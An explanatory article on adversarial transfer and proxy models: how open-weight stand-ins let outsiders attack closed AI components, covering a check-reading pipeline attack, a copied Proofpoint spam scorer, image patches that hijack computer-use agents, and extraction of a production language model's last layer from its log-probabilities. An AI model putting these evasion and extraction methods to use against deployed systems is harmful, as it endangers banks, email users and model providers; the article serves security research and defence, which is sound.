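# Open-weight models as proxies for closed components of deployed AI systems

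## Pipelines, proxy models and why errors carry over from one model to another

An open-weight model is an AI model that anyone can download and run, because its weights, the numerical values it learned in training, are public. Many AI products contain closed components, which are models whose weights the provider keeps secret and which outsiders can use only through the product. An outsider who wants to know how a closed component fails can study a proxy model, a stand-in that the outsider fully controls. Many research papers call the proxy a surrogate. The closed component, or the whole product around it, is called the target. The method works because models that do the same task tend to make some of the same mistakes, and it generally works better the more alike the two models are. Open-weight models are useful proxies because providers sometimes build closed components from them, in which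 case anyone can download a model closely related to the closed one.

### Pipelines and the final stage

Many car parks have replaced paper tickets with cameras that read number plates. The system behind the camera is a pipeline, a product built from several models or processing steps, each of which takes the output of the one before. One model finds the plate in the photograph, another step crops and straightens it, and a last model converts the cropped image into letters and digits. The billing system then charges the owner of the car with that number. The last model is the final stage, which produces the answer that the user or the next system acts on. No later step uses the photograph, so if the final stage misreads a B as an 8, the bill goes to the wrong person.

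Earlier steps in a pipeline, such as cropping or resizing, can erase a small alteration to an input before it reaches the final stage, though this is not always a large obstacle. Deepfake detectors, which decide whether a picture or video of a person is genuine, often find and crop the face before passing it to a classifier. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (Mamede, Neto and Sequeira, 2026) reviews an earlier experiment in which Neekhara and colleagues altered videos so that the changes would withstand shifts, resizing and noise. The videos also fooled detection pipelines that had not been used to prepare them. Those pipelines differed in face detection, preprocessing and classifier all at once, so the experiment could not isolate which similarity let the errors carry over.

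### What the weights give that queries do not

Anyone who has a model's weights can compute the gradient of its loss. The loss is a number that measures how wrong the model's answer is, and the gradient lists how fast the loss rises or falls as each input value changes slightly. One backward calculation through the model produces the whole list. For the 784-pixel images of handwritten digits that researchers have long used as a test, the gradient has 784 entries, each showing whether to raise or lower one pixel's value to make the answer worse.

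Query access, which lets an outsider only send inputs and see answers, yields far less information. To estimate the same list pixel by pixel, the outsider would have to send 784 altered images besides the original, and the service would have to return finely graded scores. If it returns only a label, nearly all of the altered images will get the same label as the original. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) sorts attacks into those with full access, those with access to scores, those with access to labels only, and those through a proxy, which need no contact with the target while the outsider prepares the input.

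Some query methods are much more sophisticated than going pixel by pixel, but the provider still sees every query. Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues (2023) list the usual countermeasures in *PUBDEF*: returning only the top answer, limiting the rate of queries and watching for suspicious series of them. None of these affects work on a proxy, because that work takes place on the outsider's own computer.

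### Adversarial inputs and transfer

An adversarial input is an input altered, often slightly, so that a model gets it wrong. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, introduced the term "adversarial examples" for images with changes that people can hardly perceive. They were also the first to observe transfer, in which an adversarial input prepared on one model also works on another. Transfer rates were modest. Images altered until one small digit-reading network misread all of them produced a 20.3% error rate in a smaller network of the same type and 2.7% in a network of a different design. Stronger random noise, however, caused no errors in the smaller network.

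Sitawarin and colleagues credit Papernot and colleagues with first demonstrating the practical threat, in 2016. In *Transferability in Machine Learning*, Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016) trained several types of digit classifier, five of each, on separate batches of images. Logistic regression models, which are close to linear, misread more than 94% of the images altered to fool one another; neural networks misread at least 49%. The team then used Amazon's and Google's machine-learning services to train digit classifiers whose weights stayed with the companies, and built proxies from the labels returned by 800 queries to each service. Amazon's classifier misread 96.19% of the altered images and Google's misread 88.94%. The experiment established that an outsider can mislead a remote model without its weights. The percentages are no guide to a product in use today, because both classifiers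 were simple digit readers set up for the experiment and the alterations were several times larger than those in current tests.

### A worked example with 100 weights

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, traced the effect to simple arithmetic. Suppose the target multiplies each of 100 input values by a weight, adds the products to get a score, and answers "yes" if the score is high enough. Some weights are 0.1 and the others are −0.1. An outsider may change each input value by at most 0.1, and the answer for this particular input flips if the score falls by 0.5.

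Knowing the weights, the outsider lowers every value that has a positive weight and raises every value that has a negative one. Each change lowers the score by 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, so 100 of them lower it by 1.0, twice the required amount. The score falls this far because many values each change slightly. A photograph has hundreds of thousands of values, so changes to it can be too small to see and still add up.

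Random changes of the same size have almost no effect on the score, because about half of them push it up. If the outsider tossed a coin for each of the 100 directions, the chance of the score falling by 0.5 or more would be about 1 in 3.5 million.

An outsider who has only a proxy can follow the signs of the proxy's weights instead. Each sign that matches the target's lowers the score by 0.01, and each one that doesn't raises it by 0.01. If k of the 100 signs match, the score falls by k × 0.01 − (100 − k) × 0.01 = (2k − 100) × 0.01.

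| Correct signs (k) | Fall in the target's score | Does the answer flip? |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.0 | Yes |
| 80 | 0.6 | Yes |
| 75 | 0.5 | Yes, just |
| 50 | 0 | No |

The attack still succeeds if the proxy has the wrong sign for a quarter of the weights. The threshold of 75 correct signs is specific to this input. If the target were less confident in its answer, so that a fall of 0.2 would flip it, the proxy would need only 60 correct signs. If flipping the answer took a fall of 0.9, the proxy would need 95.

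It is not obvious why a separately trained proxy would get 75 signs right. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that models trained on different samples of the same kind of data learn roughly the same weights because they generalise. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018) illustrates this with two logistic regression models that learned to tell the digit 3 from the digit 7 on different sets of images and ended up with similar weights. Goodfellow and colleagues also checked whether different models make the same mistakes. They gave images prepared on a deep network to a simple linear classifier. When both were wrong, the linear classifier chose the same wrong digit as the deep network 84.6% of the time.

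### Gradient alignment

Real models are not linear, but over a small enough change most of them behave approximately as if they were, with the gradient in the place of the weights. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, derived the general form from this approximation. The best alteration for the proxy points along the proxy's gradient. Its effect on the target is then

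rise in the target's loss ≈ ε × (length of the target's gradient) × cos θ

where ε is the size of the whole alteration and θ is the angle between the two gradients. With full access the angle is zero and the cosine is 1. The cosine is therefore the share of the full-access damage that survives when the outsider has only a proxy. The formula holds in this form when ε measures ordinary straight-line distance. With a separate limit on each input value it changes slightly, although in the example above, if the proxy's weights are also all of one size, the two versions coincide: 80 correct signs correspond to a cosine of 0.6, and 75 to a cosine of 0.5, an angle of 60 degrees.

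The length of the target's gradient depends only on the target, and a provider can shorten it by training a smoother model. The cosine between that gradient and the proxy's depends on both models.

Demontis and colleagues tested the formula on several kinds of classifier, including ones that distinguished the digits 8 and 9. They trained the targets on 5,900 images and the proxies on a separate 5,900, without querying the targets. When a proxy's gradients were better aligned with the target's, attacks built on the proxy achieved more of the error rate possible with full access to the target, and the correlation was statistically significant. Attacks built on proxies trained on only a fifth of their images caused about as many errors as attacks built on the other proxies.

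Demontis and colleagues point out that computing the cosine requires the target's gradient, which is not available for a closed component. An outsider has to infer closeness from other facts, such as the data, the design or the base model (the trained model a provider starts from when training its own).

*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports evidence against the linear explanation. In its measurements, the path from a normal input to an adversarial one crossed more bends in the network's response than a path in a random direction did, the opposite of what the linear explanation assumes. The 100-weight example therefore shows how small pushes add up, but it does not establish where adversarial inputs come from.

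A rival explanation is that errors carry over because of the training data. *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020), a survey, summarises the proposal of Ilyas and colleagues (2019) that datasets contain fragile patterns, which help to predict the right answer but can be reversed by a small alteration. Any model trained on such data will learn these patterns, whatever its design. The two explanations can be reconciled, since models that rely on the same fragile patterns should also have gradients that point in similar directions. Gradient alignment remains the working explanation, and *Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision-Language Pre-training Models via Surrogate-Specific Bias Correction* (2026) applies it to current models that process images and text together.

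### How much similarity is enough

Recent measurements show that an attack's success rate can drop sharply as the target model becomes less similar to the proxy. In tests by Wang and colleagues, a basic method misled the proxy on 99.6% of images, another network of the same broad family on 36.5%, and a vision transformer, which has a quite different design, on 7.5%. A more elaborate method raised the last two figures to 84.6% and 46.3%, so a low success rate may reflect a weak attack as much as a dissimilar proxy.

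Mamede and colleagues measured how much different kinds of similarity between models help attacks transfer. They trained 60 deepfake detectors, covering every combination of six network designs, two kinds of pretraining and five sets of training data, and tested two attack methods on all 3,540 ordered pairs. Under the first method, sharing the exact network design added 22 percentage points to the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the target gives the wrong output the attacker wanted. Under the second, shared pretraining added 21 points and shared training data 19. The average success rate over all pairs was low, at 7.21% for the first method and 19.52% for the second.

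The risk to a given product can differ from those averages. Mamede and colleagues excluded every proxy that had the target's network design or its full training data. They counted an image as a success if any version prepared on the remaining proxies fooled the target, and 64.48% of images succeeded. This is an upper limit, because an outsider does not know in advance which version will work. Even so, a provider cannot count on an outsider using a single, unsuitable proxy.

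Some published rates are too high for the opposite reason. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) argues this about the common test procedure, which allows fairly large alterations and accepts any wrong answer.

*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* found that the choice of proxy alone could produce high rates under those rules. Forcing one chosen wrong answer is much harder, and the 2020 survey notes that such attacks rarely transfer. The distinction disappears when the final stage has only two possible answers, as in a spam filter, because the only wrong answer is the one the attacker wants.

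Transfer is also limited to changes in the input, because two models can agree on a task and still encode it differently. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) reports that changes to an image carried over between classifiers, while changes to the numbers inside a classifier, partway through its calculation, hardly carried over.

### Three ways to get a proxy

MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, maintains ATLAS, a public catalogue of attack techniques against AI systems. Its entry *Create Proxy AI Model* describes proxies as a way to simulate complete access to the target offline, and lists three ways to get one. A related entry, *Black-Box Transfer*, adds the condition that the proxies be "close enough" to the target, but gives no numerical threshold.

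The easiest way to get a proxy is to use an existing model, which MITRE covers under *Use Pre-Trained Model*. This takes little more than a download, but the outsider has to know or guess which public model resembles the target. The clearest case is a check-reading system whose final stage was a public model, so the proxy and the component were the same model. ATLAS advises providers to limit what they publish about their models so that outsiders have less information for finding a match.

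An outsider can also train a proxy from public material that resembles what the provider used. Such material includes data, model designs and pre-trained models, according to MITRE's *Train Proxy via Gathered AI Artifacts*. Demontis and colleagues showed with digit-recognition models that this can work without querying the target. The software company Cursor built its closed coding model, Composer 2, on open weights, so an outsider could start from the same base model, though without Cursor's own training data.

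The remaining way to get a proxy is to train one on the target's own answers. MITRE's *Train Proxy via Replication* describes an outsider repeatedly querying the target and using its answers as labels for a new model. Papernot and colleagues did this to Amazon's and Google's classifiers. The example from a commercial product is the spam scorer of Proofpoint, an email-security company. Replication requires querying the target, which the provider may notice. However, according to *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, the transfer rate rises as the copy matches the target's decisions more accurately, so the outsider can raise it by improving the copy.

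## A check-reading system whose final stage was a public model

Banks process photographs of checks with pipelines much like the car-park system. One model finds and crops the written amount, and a final stage reads the digits. *Keep on Swimming* (Collado and Stangl, 2024), a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, examined how much an outsider has to know about such a pipeline to make it misread the amount. Collado and Stangl, who worked at the AI-security company HiddenLayer, built their pipeline from two public models. They assumed that the outsider has a proxy for the final stage and can only query the cropping model. With that access, their attack made the pipeline output a chosen wrong amount in 16 of 20 attempts.

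### A proxy for the final stage only

Established attacks on a pipeline usually require a proxy for the whole product, or enough knowledge of the early steps to imitate them. Collado and Stangl argue that an outsider often has neither. The early steps may include private preprocessing or a defence unknown to outsiders, and a query limit may stop them from training a copy. The last model is easier to match if the provider took it from a public source or trained it on public data.

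The survey *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that this assumption is realistic. Systems that handle both images and text often combine reusable or open-source parts with proprietary ones, and according to the survey, knowing some of the parts can be enough to attack the system.

Let x be the photograph of the check, h1 the cropping model and h2 the final stage. The product's answer is then

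h2(h1(x))

With a proxy for h2, the outsider can find an alteration δ that makes the final stage read a chosen amount from the crop, so that h2(h1(x) + δ) gives, for example, 100.00 instead of 79.12. The product doesn't accept crops, however. The outsider has to paste the altered crop back into the photograph, and the product then runs the cropping model on the altered photograph. The attack works as planned if

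h1(x + δ) = h1(x) + δ

which means that the cropping model cuts out exactly the same rectangle as before. It often doesn't, because it is a neural network too, and the alteration has changed its input. The rectangle moves slightly, and the final stage receives a picture in which the alteration is no longer where the outsider put it.

The 100-weight example from the previous section shows why a small shift can matter. An alteration that matches all 100 signs lowers the target's score by 1.0. If the crop moves by one place, each change is multiplied by the neighbouring weight instead. When the signs of neighbouring weights are unrelated, about half of the changes lower the score and half raise it, so they roughly cancel out. Real image models are not linear and neighbouring pixels are related, so the alteration usually keeps some of its effect.

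### Starting again from the new crop

In Collado and Stangl's method, the outsider uses the proxy to alter the crop a little, pastes it back into the photograph and runs the cropping model again. If the rectangle hasn't moved, the outsider keeps altering the same crop. If it has moved, the outsider continues from the new crop, which already contains most of the earlier changes. The process ends when the whole pipeline returns the chosen amount or the outsider reaches a preset limit.

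The outsider needs only the cropping model's output, not its weights or gradients, but that output must be something that can be put back into the original input. A crop qualifies because it is a piece of the photograph, whereas a list of measurements calculated from the photograph would not, because there is no obvious place to paste a changed measurement. Collado and Stangl suggest, without having tested it, that some text systems also qualify, such as one in which a first model picks out quotations from a document and another model answers questions from them.

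### Results from 20 attempts

The experiment used CRAFT, a model that finds text in images, for cropping and a public Microsoft handwriting-reading model as the final stage. Collado and Stangl compared three attacks that all altered crops with the same technique. This technique requires the weights of the reading model's image encoder, which turns a picture into the numbers the rest of the model works on.

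The plain attack alters the crop and pastes it back without checking what the cropping model does next. The crop-robust attack prepares for small shifts in the crop by averaging gradients over several random crops. *Keep on Swimming* is the method the paper proposes.

An attempt counted as a success only if the pipeline returned exactly the chosen amount for the full photograph. The table also gives the average number of single-character insertions, deletions or substitutions needed to turn the model's answer into the chosen amount. Mean squared error measures how much the attack changed the photograph. The 95% intervals use Wilson's formula, which suits small samples.

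| | Plain | Crop-robust | *Keep on Swimming* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successes out of 20 | 1 (5%) | 5 (25%) | 16 (80%) |
| 95% interval | 1–24% | 11–47% | 58–92% |
| Edits from chosen amount, crop alone | 0.7 | 0.85 | 0.05 |
| Edits from chosen amount, full photograph | 4.8 | 2.25 | 1.1 |
| Mean squared error | 0.39 | 0.53 | 0.48 |
| Seconds per attempt | 50 | 375 | 85 |

The cropping step made the plain attack much less effective. The final stage's answer was on average less than one character edit away from the chosen amount when it received the altered crop directly, but almost five edits away when the altered photograph went through the whole pipeline. Turning 79.12 into 100.00 takes five edits, so the plain attack usually got no closer to the chosen amount than an unaltered check would have.

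*Keep on Swimming* reports an average of 0.05 edits over 20 attempts, which is one wrong character in total. So the final stage read the exact chosen amount from 19 of the 20 crops, and the whole pipeline read it from 16 of the 20 photographs. The 22 wrong characters on full photographs all came from the four failures, an average of 5.5 each. The alteration had almost no effect when it did not survive the cropping.

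Twenty attempts are few, but the intervals for 80% and 25% do not overlap, so the advantage of *Keep on Swimming* over the crop-robust attack is unlikely to be luck. The difference between 5% and 25% is less certain, because those intervals overlap widely. The crop-robust attack probably had some effect, since its answers on full photographs were closer to the chosen amount than those of the plain attack. But it had to work for many possible crops, while *Keep on Swimming* had to work only for the one the cropping model made.

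Collado and Stangl's claim of 9.4% smaller alterations refers to the crop-robust attack (0.48 against 0.53). The plain attack changed the photographs least. These averages include failed attempts, so they do not show how large an alteration a successful attack needed.

Collado and Stangl had first tried to attack the whole pipeline without a proxy, using HopSkipJumpAttack, which relies only on the target's answers. The attack produced the chosen answer. In the example they show, the pipeline read 25.86 as 100.00, but the changes were so obvious that no one would have taken the image for a normal check. They developed *Keep on Swimming* after that failure.

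### How much protection the hidden step gave

Only 1 of 20 plain attacks succeeded on the whole pipeline, compared with 16 of 20 attacks that accounted for the cropping model. The cropping model did not cause every failure, because the final stage sometimes did not read the altered crop as the chosen amount even when it received the crop directly. Earlier work on simpler preprocessing also found that attacks do much worse when they ignore a step. *Preprocessors Matter! Realistic Decision-Based Attacks on Machine Learning Systems* (Sitawarin, Tramèr and Carlini, 2022) reports that adding a single processing step in front of an image classifier made the best query-based attacks of the time up to seven times less effective. Most such steps discard some changes to the image, and an attack that doesn't account for this wastes queries on changes that never reach the classifier.

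That protection depends on the outsider not knowing the step. On a poster about the same work, Sitawarin and colleagues report that attacks designed around a known step outperformed attacks that ignored it, and they propose a way to identify an unknown step through queries. Also in 2022, *Rethinking Image-Scaling Attacks* reported that most defences built into the resizing step were ineffective against attacks that jointly exploited weaknesses in that step and the model behind it.

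The cropping model in the check pipeline was a trained network that responded differently to each image, unlike resizing and compression, which are fixed calculations. Collado and Stangl's result therefore extends the earlier finding to a harder kind of hidden step. A provider should not count on such a step to protect a final stage that outsiders can copy.

### What an imperfect proxy would achieve

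The proxy and the final stage were the same public model, so the outsider's gradients were exactly right and the experiment did not test an imperfect proxy. Collado and Stangl acknowledge this and say that it doesn't affect their results, because all three attacks had the same advantage. That is a reasonable defence of the comparison between the attacks, but not of the 80% success rate itself, which would fall if the proxy differed from the final stage.

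About 16 of the 19 alterations that fooled the final stage (84%) also survived the cropping. With a less similar proxy, perhaps only half of the alterations would carry over to the real final stage. If carrying over were independent of surviving the cropping, the success rate would then be roughly 0.84 × 0.5 = 42%. If only a fifth carried over, it would be roughly 17%.

Even a fifth may be too high an estimate for a single proxy, because the attack has to produce one particular wrong amount, and alterations of that kind rarely transfer between different models. Mamede and colleagues' deepfake experiments suggest that an outsider could partly compensate by preparing versions on several proxies.

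None of this helps a provider that uses a public model unchanged as its final stage. The experiment's assumption is then correct, and the outsider only has to work out which model it is.

### Access to the cropping step

The method also requires the outsider to query the cropping model repeatedly and see where it cuts. Many products show outsiders only the final answer. They would then have to guess from a misread amount whether the rectangle had moved or the alteration was too weak, which would make the attack slower and less reliable.

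Collado and Stangl did not count the queries and leave that to future work, but they expect the number to be well below what an outsider would need to build a proxy for the cropping model. Each query gives the provider a chance to notice, so rate limits and query monitoring become useful again.

The experiment may also understate the danger, because CRAFT is a public model too and Collado and Stangl only treated it as closed. An outsider who recognised a real product's cropping model could run both stages offline and send nothing to the product until the altered check was ready.

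Two design choices make it harder to apply the 80% to a real bank. Collado and Stangl used only checks on which CRAFT had correctly found the amount, so the figure does not cover badly photographed checks. They also altered image files, and printing and rephotographing an altered check could erase small changes. Song and Shmatikov had already raised this problem in *Fooling OCR Systems with Adversarial Text Images* (2018), which lists physical realisability and transfer among the limitations of their attack on Tesseract, a public text-reading program. Collado and Stangl say that outsiders could not immediately use their attack against a product in service.

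### Commercial systems read the amount twice

A check states its amount once in numerals and once in words. Collado and Stangl attacked only the numerals. In *Adversarial Attacks on Binary Image Recognition Systems* (2020), Balkanski, Chase and colleagues had already tested the kind of software that banks use, which they licensed from companies that supply most of the major US banks. In that software, one model reads the numerals and another reads the words. The software flags the check if the two amounts differ or if either model's confidence is low.

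An outsider therefore has to make both models report the same wrong amount. Balkanski and colleagues did this on 19 of 111 checks (17.1%, with a 95% interval of about 11–25%). In one case, the software read a check for $401 as $701, with at least 80% confidence in both readings.

Without a proxy, they used the confidence scores that the software returned with each answer to tell whether a change to the image was helping. When the attack succeeded with both models at least 50% confident of the wrong amount, it took an average of 1,615 queries for the numerals and 8,757 for the words. Balkanski and colleagues described each query as expensive.

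The 17.1% and the 80% are not directly comparable. The commercial software worked on pure black-and-white images, where an attacker can only flip whole pixels, not change them faintly, and Balkanski and colleagues had no access to its weights. The software's comparison of the numeral and word amounts still matters for the partial-proxy attack. An outsider with a perfect proxy for the numeral reader and none for the word reader would probably produce a check with two different amounts, which the software would flag.

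Newer systems may weaken that safeguard. Multimodal models, which process images and text together, can read a whole check at once, so the same model may supply both amounts. *CARLAR Influence* (Choi, Paul and Singh, 2026), a study by researchers at the bank BNY, tested two models from 2025, GPT-4.1 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, on 722 checks whose two amounts differ. The checks came from three public collections, and the models reported matching amounts on 4.0% to 9.7% of them, depending on the collection.

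The rate rose sharply when a model had to report numerals it couldn't see. On 124 of the checks, Choi and colleagues blacked out the numerals in the image used to read them but left the words visible. GPT-4.1 then returned matching amounts on 71.0% of the checks and Claude on 52.4%. The models probably filled in the missing numerals from the words, although Choi and colleagues caution that matching answers don't prove it.

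The percentages show that two matching amounts from one model are weaker evidence than two matching amounts from separate models. They are not attack success rates, because nobody in this study was trying to deceive the models. Confidence scores did not make up for this weakness. In a separate test on a broader set of 243 checks, some with only one recorded amount, GPT-4.1's stated confidence in the numerals averaged 94.9 out of 100 when it wrongly reported a match, compared with 83.7 over all checks. Choi and colleagues mention sending doubtful checks to a person as a possible safeguard, but warn that neither low confidence nor a mismatch is enough on its own to find them all.

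### The most approximable component

Collado and Stangl conjecture at the end of their paper that if systems made of several models inherit the vulnerability of the model that is easiest to approximate, then products already have serious weaknesses, and the spread of AI agents will make them worse. Their experiment is one example that fits this conjecture. The pipeline had two steps, the hidden one only selected part of the input, and nothing checked the final answer.

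The commercial check software is a counterexample to the general form of the conjecture, because an outsider who can approximate one of its two readers still has to defeat the other. A pipeline seems to inherit a component's weakness when later steps use that component's output without checking it, but it may not when an independent component has to produce the same result.

The closest follow-up test with an imperfect proxy concerns a different kind of harm, slowing a system down. In *AESOP*, Li, Ji and colleagues (2026) attacked pipelines in which an object detector passes each thing it finds to further models. A traffic system, for example, might pass people to a face recogniser and cars to a number-plate reader. An altered image made the detector report many objects that weren't there, of the type that needed the most processing, and the later models had to work through all of them.

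With full access to the models, the attack multiplied computation by up to 2,407, a factor it reached on the expressway-surveillance pipeline. Li and colleagues then prepared alterations on one public detector and tried them on two others, a larger model from the same family and a smaller one from a different family. Across five pipelines, these alterations multiplied computation by between 3.6 and 58.3. On the expressway-surveillance pipeline, the factor was 16 for the detector from the same family and 58 for the one from the different family.

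The related detector was affected more when measured by the number of detections passed on per image, with about 65 compared with 34 for the unrelated detector. The unrelated detector's higher number is misleading because that detector normally needs little computation, so the same amount of extra work is a larger multiple of its normal amount.

These results support a weaker version of the conjecture. An imperfect proxy for one component was enough to disrupt other components that the outsider had not approximated, although most of the effect possible with full access was lost. The outsider also had more access than most outsiders have to a closed product, because Li and colleagues assumed that the outsider knew the pipeline's layout and could query each component separately. They built the five pipelines with untrained weights, which they note limits any conclusion that depends on the models'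 accuracy. Causing extra computation is also easier than making a system read one particular wrong amount, because any false detection of the right type adds computation.

Li and colleagues also built a traffic pipeline from fully trained models and used it to test defences. Under sustained attack, its speed fell from 0.578 images per second to 0.006. Raising the detector's confidence threshold increased the speed only to 0.009. Limiting the queues between the models restored the speed, but the pipeline then discarded 96.7% of the detections. Such a limit protects the later models from overload but does not correct the detector's errors.

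AI agents that operate a computer are closer to what Collado and Stangl had in mind. Aichberger, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *MIP against Agent*, showed that altered image patches on the screen can hijack such agents. The agents capture a screenshot, parse and analyse it, and then act through mouse clicks and keyboard input. The final stage outputs an action on the user's computer, so a wrong answer can do damage at once unless the designers added a check before the action.

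Collado and Stangl mention, but do not endorse, the view that their result is a reason to keep model weights secret. Secrecy would remove the ready-made proxy their experiment relied on, but an outsider can also learn about a closed component from its answers. Collado and Stangl cite the recovery of a production language model's last layer as an example.

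## Two systems whose own outputs gave them away: Proofpoint's spam scorer and OpenAI's last layer

Even when a provider keeps a model's weights secret, the model's answers depend on those weights, and the more numerical detail the answers contain, the more an outsider can work out. In 2019, Proofpoint's email filter wrote its scores into the messages it scanned, and two security researchers used those scores to train a copy of its spam scorer. Until March 2024, OpenAI's interface let users reconstruct a model's score for every possible next token, and a research team used those scores to calculate the last layer of two OpenAI models.

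### Spam scores as training labels

Proofpoint's filter added a line with scores from MLX, its spam-detection engine, to the email header, a block of technical lines that most mail programs hide. A sender normally never sees what the recipient's filter adds. But Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) describes how a message to a nonexistent address could pass through the filter to the customer's mail server, which would bounce it back to the sender with the scores attached.

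Pearce and Landers (2019) published *Proofpoint Functional Extraction*, a set of scored emails and the code for training a copy of Proofpoint's spam scorer on them, to accompany a talk at the security conference DerbyCon. *ProofPoint Evasion*, PromptRiskDB's reproduction of the case record in MITRE's ATLAS catalogue, describes their steps. The email headers contained several scores, and Pearce and Landers chose one that correlated with the others. This score was usually between 1 and 999, and a higher score meant a safer email.

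Pearce and Landers then trained a neural network on these emails to predict each one's score from its words, ignoring their order. They needed neither Proofpoint's training data nor the design of its model. They could then search their copy offline for words that raised or lowered the predicted score. Emails they wrote with this knowledge received better scores from the real filter.

### Why a score teaches more than a verdict

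Suppose a filter starts every email at 600 points, adds or subtracts a fixed number for each word, and delivers any email that scores at least 500. An outsider tests two words.

| Words added to the email | Score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| None | 600 | Delivered |
| "meeting" | 640 | Delivered |
| "discount" | 520 | Delivered |
| Both | 560 | Delivered |

The four verdicts are identical, so they don't show which of the two words helps. The scores show that "meeting" adds 40 points and "discount" subtracts 80, and the last row confirms that the two effects are additive. To learn this from verdicts, the outsider would have to find emails that score close to 500 and look for single words that change the verdict. Each test yields at most one bit of information, whereas a whole-number score from 1 to 999 can carry almost ten.

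If the toy filter used 10,000 words, 10,001 sufficiently different scored emails would determine the starting score and the effect of every word. A real spam engine may not simply add up the effects of words, which is one reason to train a neural network instead of solving equations. The network only approximates the filter, but it learns from how high each email scores as well as from whether the score crosses the threshold.

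### How serious the flaw was

MITRE published the flaw in March 2020 as CVE-2019-20634 in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. Its severity score is 3.7 out of 10, which counts as low. An attacker needs no password and no help from a user, but the attack is complex. The score includes a small loss of confidentiality, for the leak of information about the model. It includes no loss of integrity or availability, so it excludes any spam that gets through as a result of the leak. Under the standard formula, a small loss of integrity would have raised the score to 4.8, which counts as medium.

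Proofpoint argued the copy was of limited use to an attacker. It said the vast majority of its customers ran MLX alongside a newer engine, which outsiders could not copy from a batch of old scores because it updated its scoring in real time and separately for each recipient. It added that MLX played no part in detecting viruses or malware, and that the copied number was an interim score that the product did not use directly to block spam.

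If so, Pearce and Landers had approximated an intermediate step of a pipeline, and a better interim score would not always have changed the verdict. AVID's *ProofPoint Evasion* (2023), an entry in a public database of AI vulnerabilities, gives a simpler account, in which the filter marks an email as spam when its overall score is too low. The two accounts are consistent if the interim score fed into the overall one, but neither MITRE nor Proofpoint states how much it affected that score or what share of the altered emails reached an inbox. The case is good evidence that outsiders can copy a scorer from its scores and use the copy to improve an email's score, but weaker evidence that they could have delivered malicious email to a customer who used both engines.

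Proofpoint also pointed out that it updated its spam rules every five minutes. The updates would make a copy outdated only if they changed how the words the copy had learned affected spam scores, and Proofpoint gave no figures on this.

Customers could protect themselves by turning on recipient verification, which rejects mail to nonexistent addresses before it reaches a server that might bounce it. They could also stop the filter from adding the scores to the header. Proofpoint called this optional and said it had no effect on filtering, because customers used the header mainly to see scoring results in other services. The company later sponsored a student project at Harvey Mudd College, *Developing Tools for Testing Adversarial Attacks Against Natural Language Classifiers* (2023), which improved tools for testing how malicious text can evade Proofpoint's models while remaining readable.

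### How a language model scores the next token

Pearce and Landers could only imitate Proofpoint's scorer, but an outsider can calculate part of a typical language model from its outputs, because those outputs follow an exact equation.

Before a language model produces a token, it condenses the text so far into a list of d numbers, h. The number d is the model's width, which researchers also call its hidden dimension. The last layer is a table of weights, W, with one row of d weights for each token in the vocabulary. Multiplying the table by h gives the scores of all the tokens:

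y = Wh

A fixed formula, the softmax, then turns the scores into probabilities. The vocabulary is usually much larger than the width d. For example, GPT-4's vocabulary has about 100,000 tokens, while the largest of Meta's first LLaMA models (2023) has a width of 8,192.

The last layer is the last calculation inside one model, whereas a pipeline's final stage is a whole model, which may contain dozens of layers.

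Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, used the fact that such long lists of scores depend on so few numbers. Suppose an outsider sends n prompts and writes the resulting lists of scores side by side as the columns of a table Q. Then

Q = WH

where the columns of H are the hidden lists h for the n prompts. Every column of Q is a mixture of the d columns of W, so Q cannot have more than d independent columns, however many prompts the outsider sends. In mathematical terms, its rank is at most d. The rank is exactly d if W and H both have rank d, which Carlini and colleagues found to be true of the larger models they tested.

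### A worked example with five tokens

The model in this example has five tokens and a width of 2. The outsider sends three prompts and sees only the three columns of scores on the right.

| Token | Its weights in W | Prompt A, h = (1, 2) | Prompt B, h = (3, 1) | Prompt C, h = (0, 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| 2 | 0, 1 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| 3 | 1, 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| 4 | 2, 1 | 4 | 7 | 5 |
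| 5 | 1, −1 | −1 | 2 | −5 |

To test whether column C is a mixture of columns A and B, the outsider looks for two numbers, a and b, that reproduce the first two scores in C:

a × 1 + b × 3 = 0
a × 2 + b × 1 = 5

The solution is a = 3 and b = −1. The same mixture correctly predicts the other three scores in C: 3 × 3 − 4 = 5 for token 3, 3 × 4 − 7 = 5 for token 4, and 3 × (−1) − 2 = −5 for token 5. The scores from any further prompt will always pass this test, but five unrelated numbers almost never would. There are two independent columns, so the width is 2.

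For thousands of columns, a computer does the same job using singular value decomposition. This produces singular values, which measure how far the columns spread out in each independent direction. The number of non-zero values is the rank. For the three columns above, the singular values are about 13.1, 6.2 and 0.

The outsider has to collect more than d columns. Prompts A and B alone would give two non-zero values, as any two unrelated columns would, so the outsider could not tell whether a third prompt would add another.

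Computers round numbers, so in a real model the values beyond the width are tiny instead of zero. The outsider therefore looks for the sharpest drop between one value and the next. Carlini and colleagues checked the method on six public models whose widths they knew. For five of them, it gave the correct width or was off by one. For GPT-2 Small, whose nominal width is 768, it gave 757, and a closer look showed that the model effectively used only 757 dimensions.

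### From log-probabilities to scores

No provider that Carlini and colleagues knew of returned the full list of scores. Several returned log-probabilities for the few most likely tokens. The log-probability of token i is

log p_i = y_i − log(sum of exp(y_j) over all tokens j)

The second term is the same for every token after a given prompt, so it cancels when the outsider subtracts one log-probability from another, leaving the difference between the two tokens' scores. Scores measured relative to one reference token have the same limit on rank.

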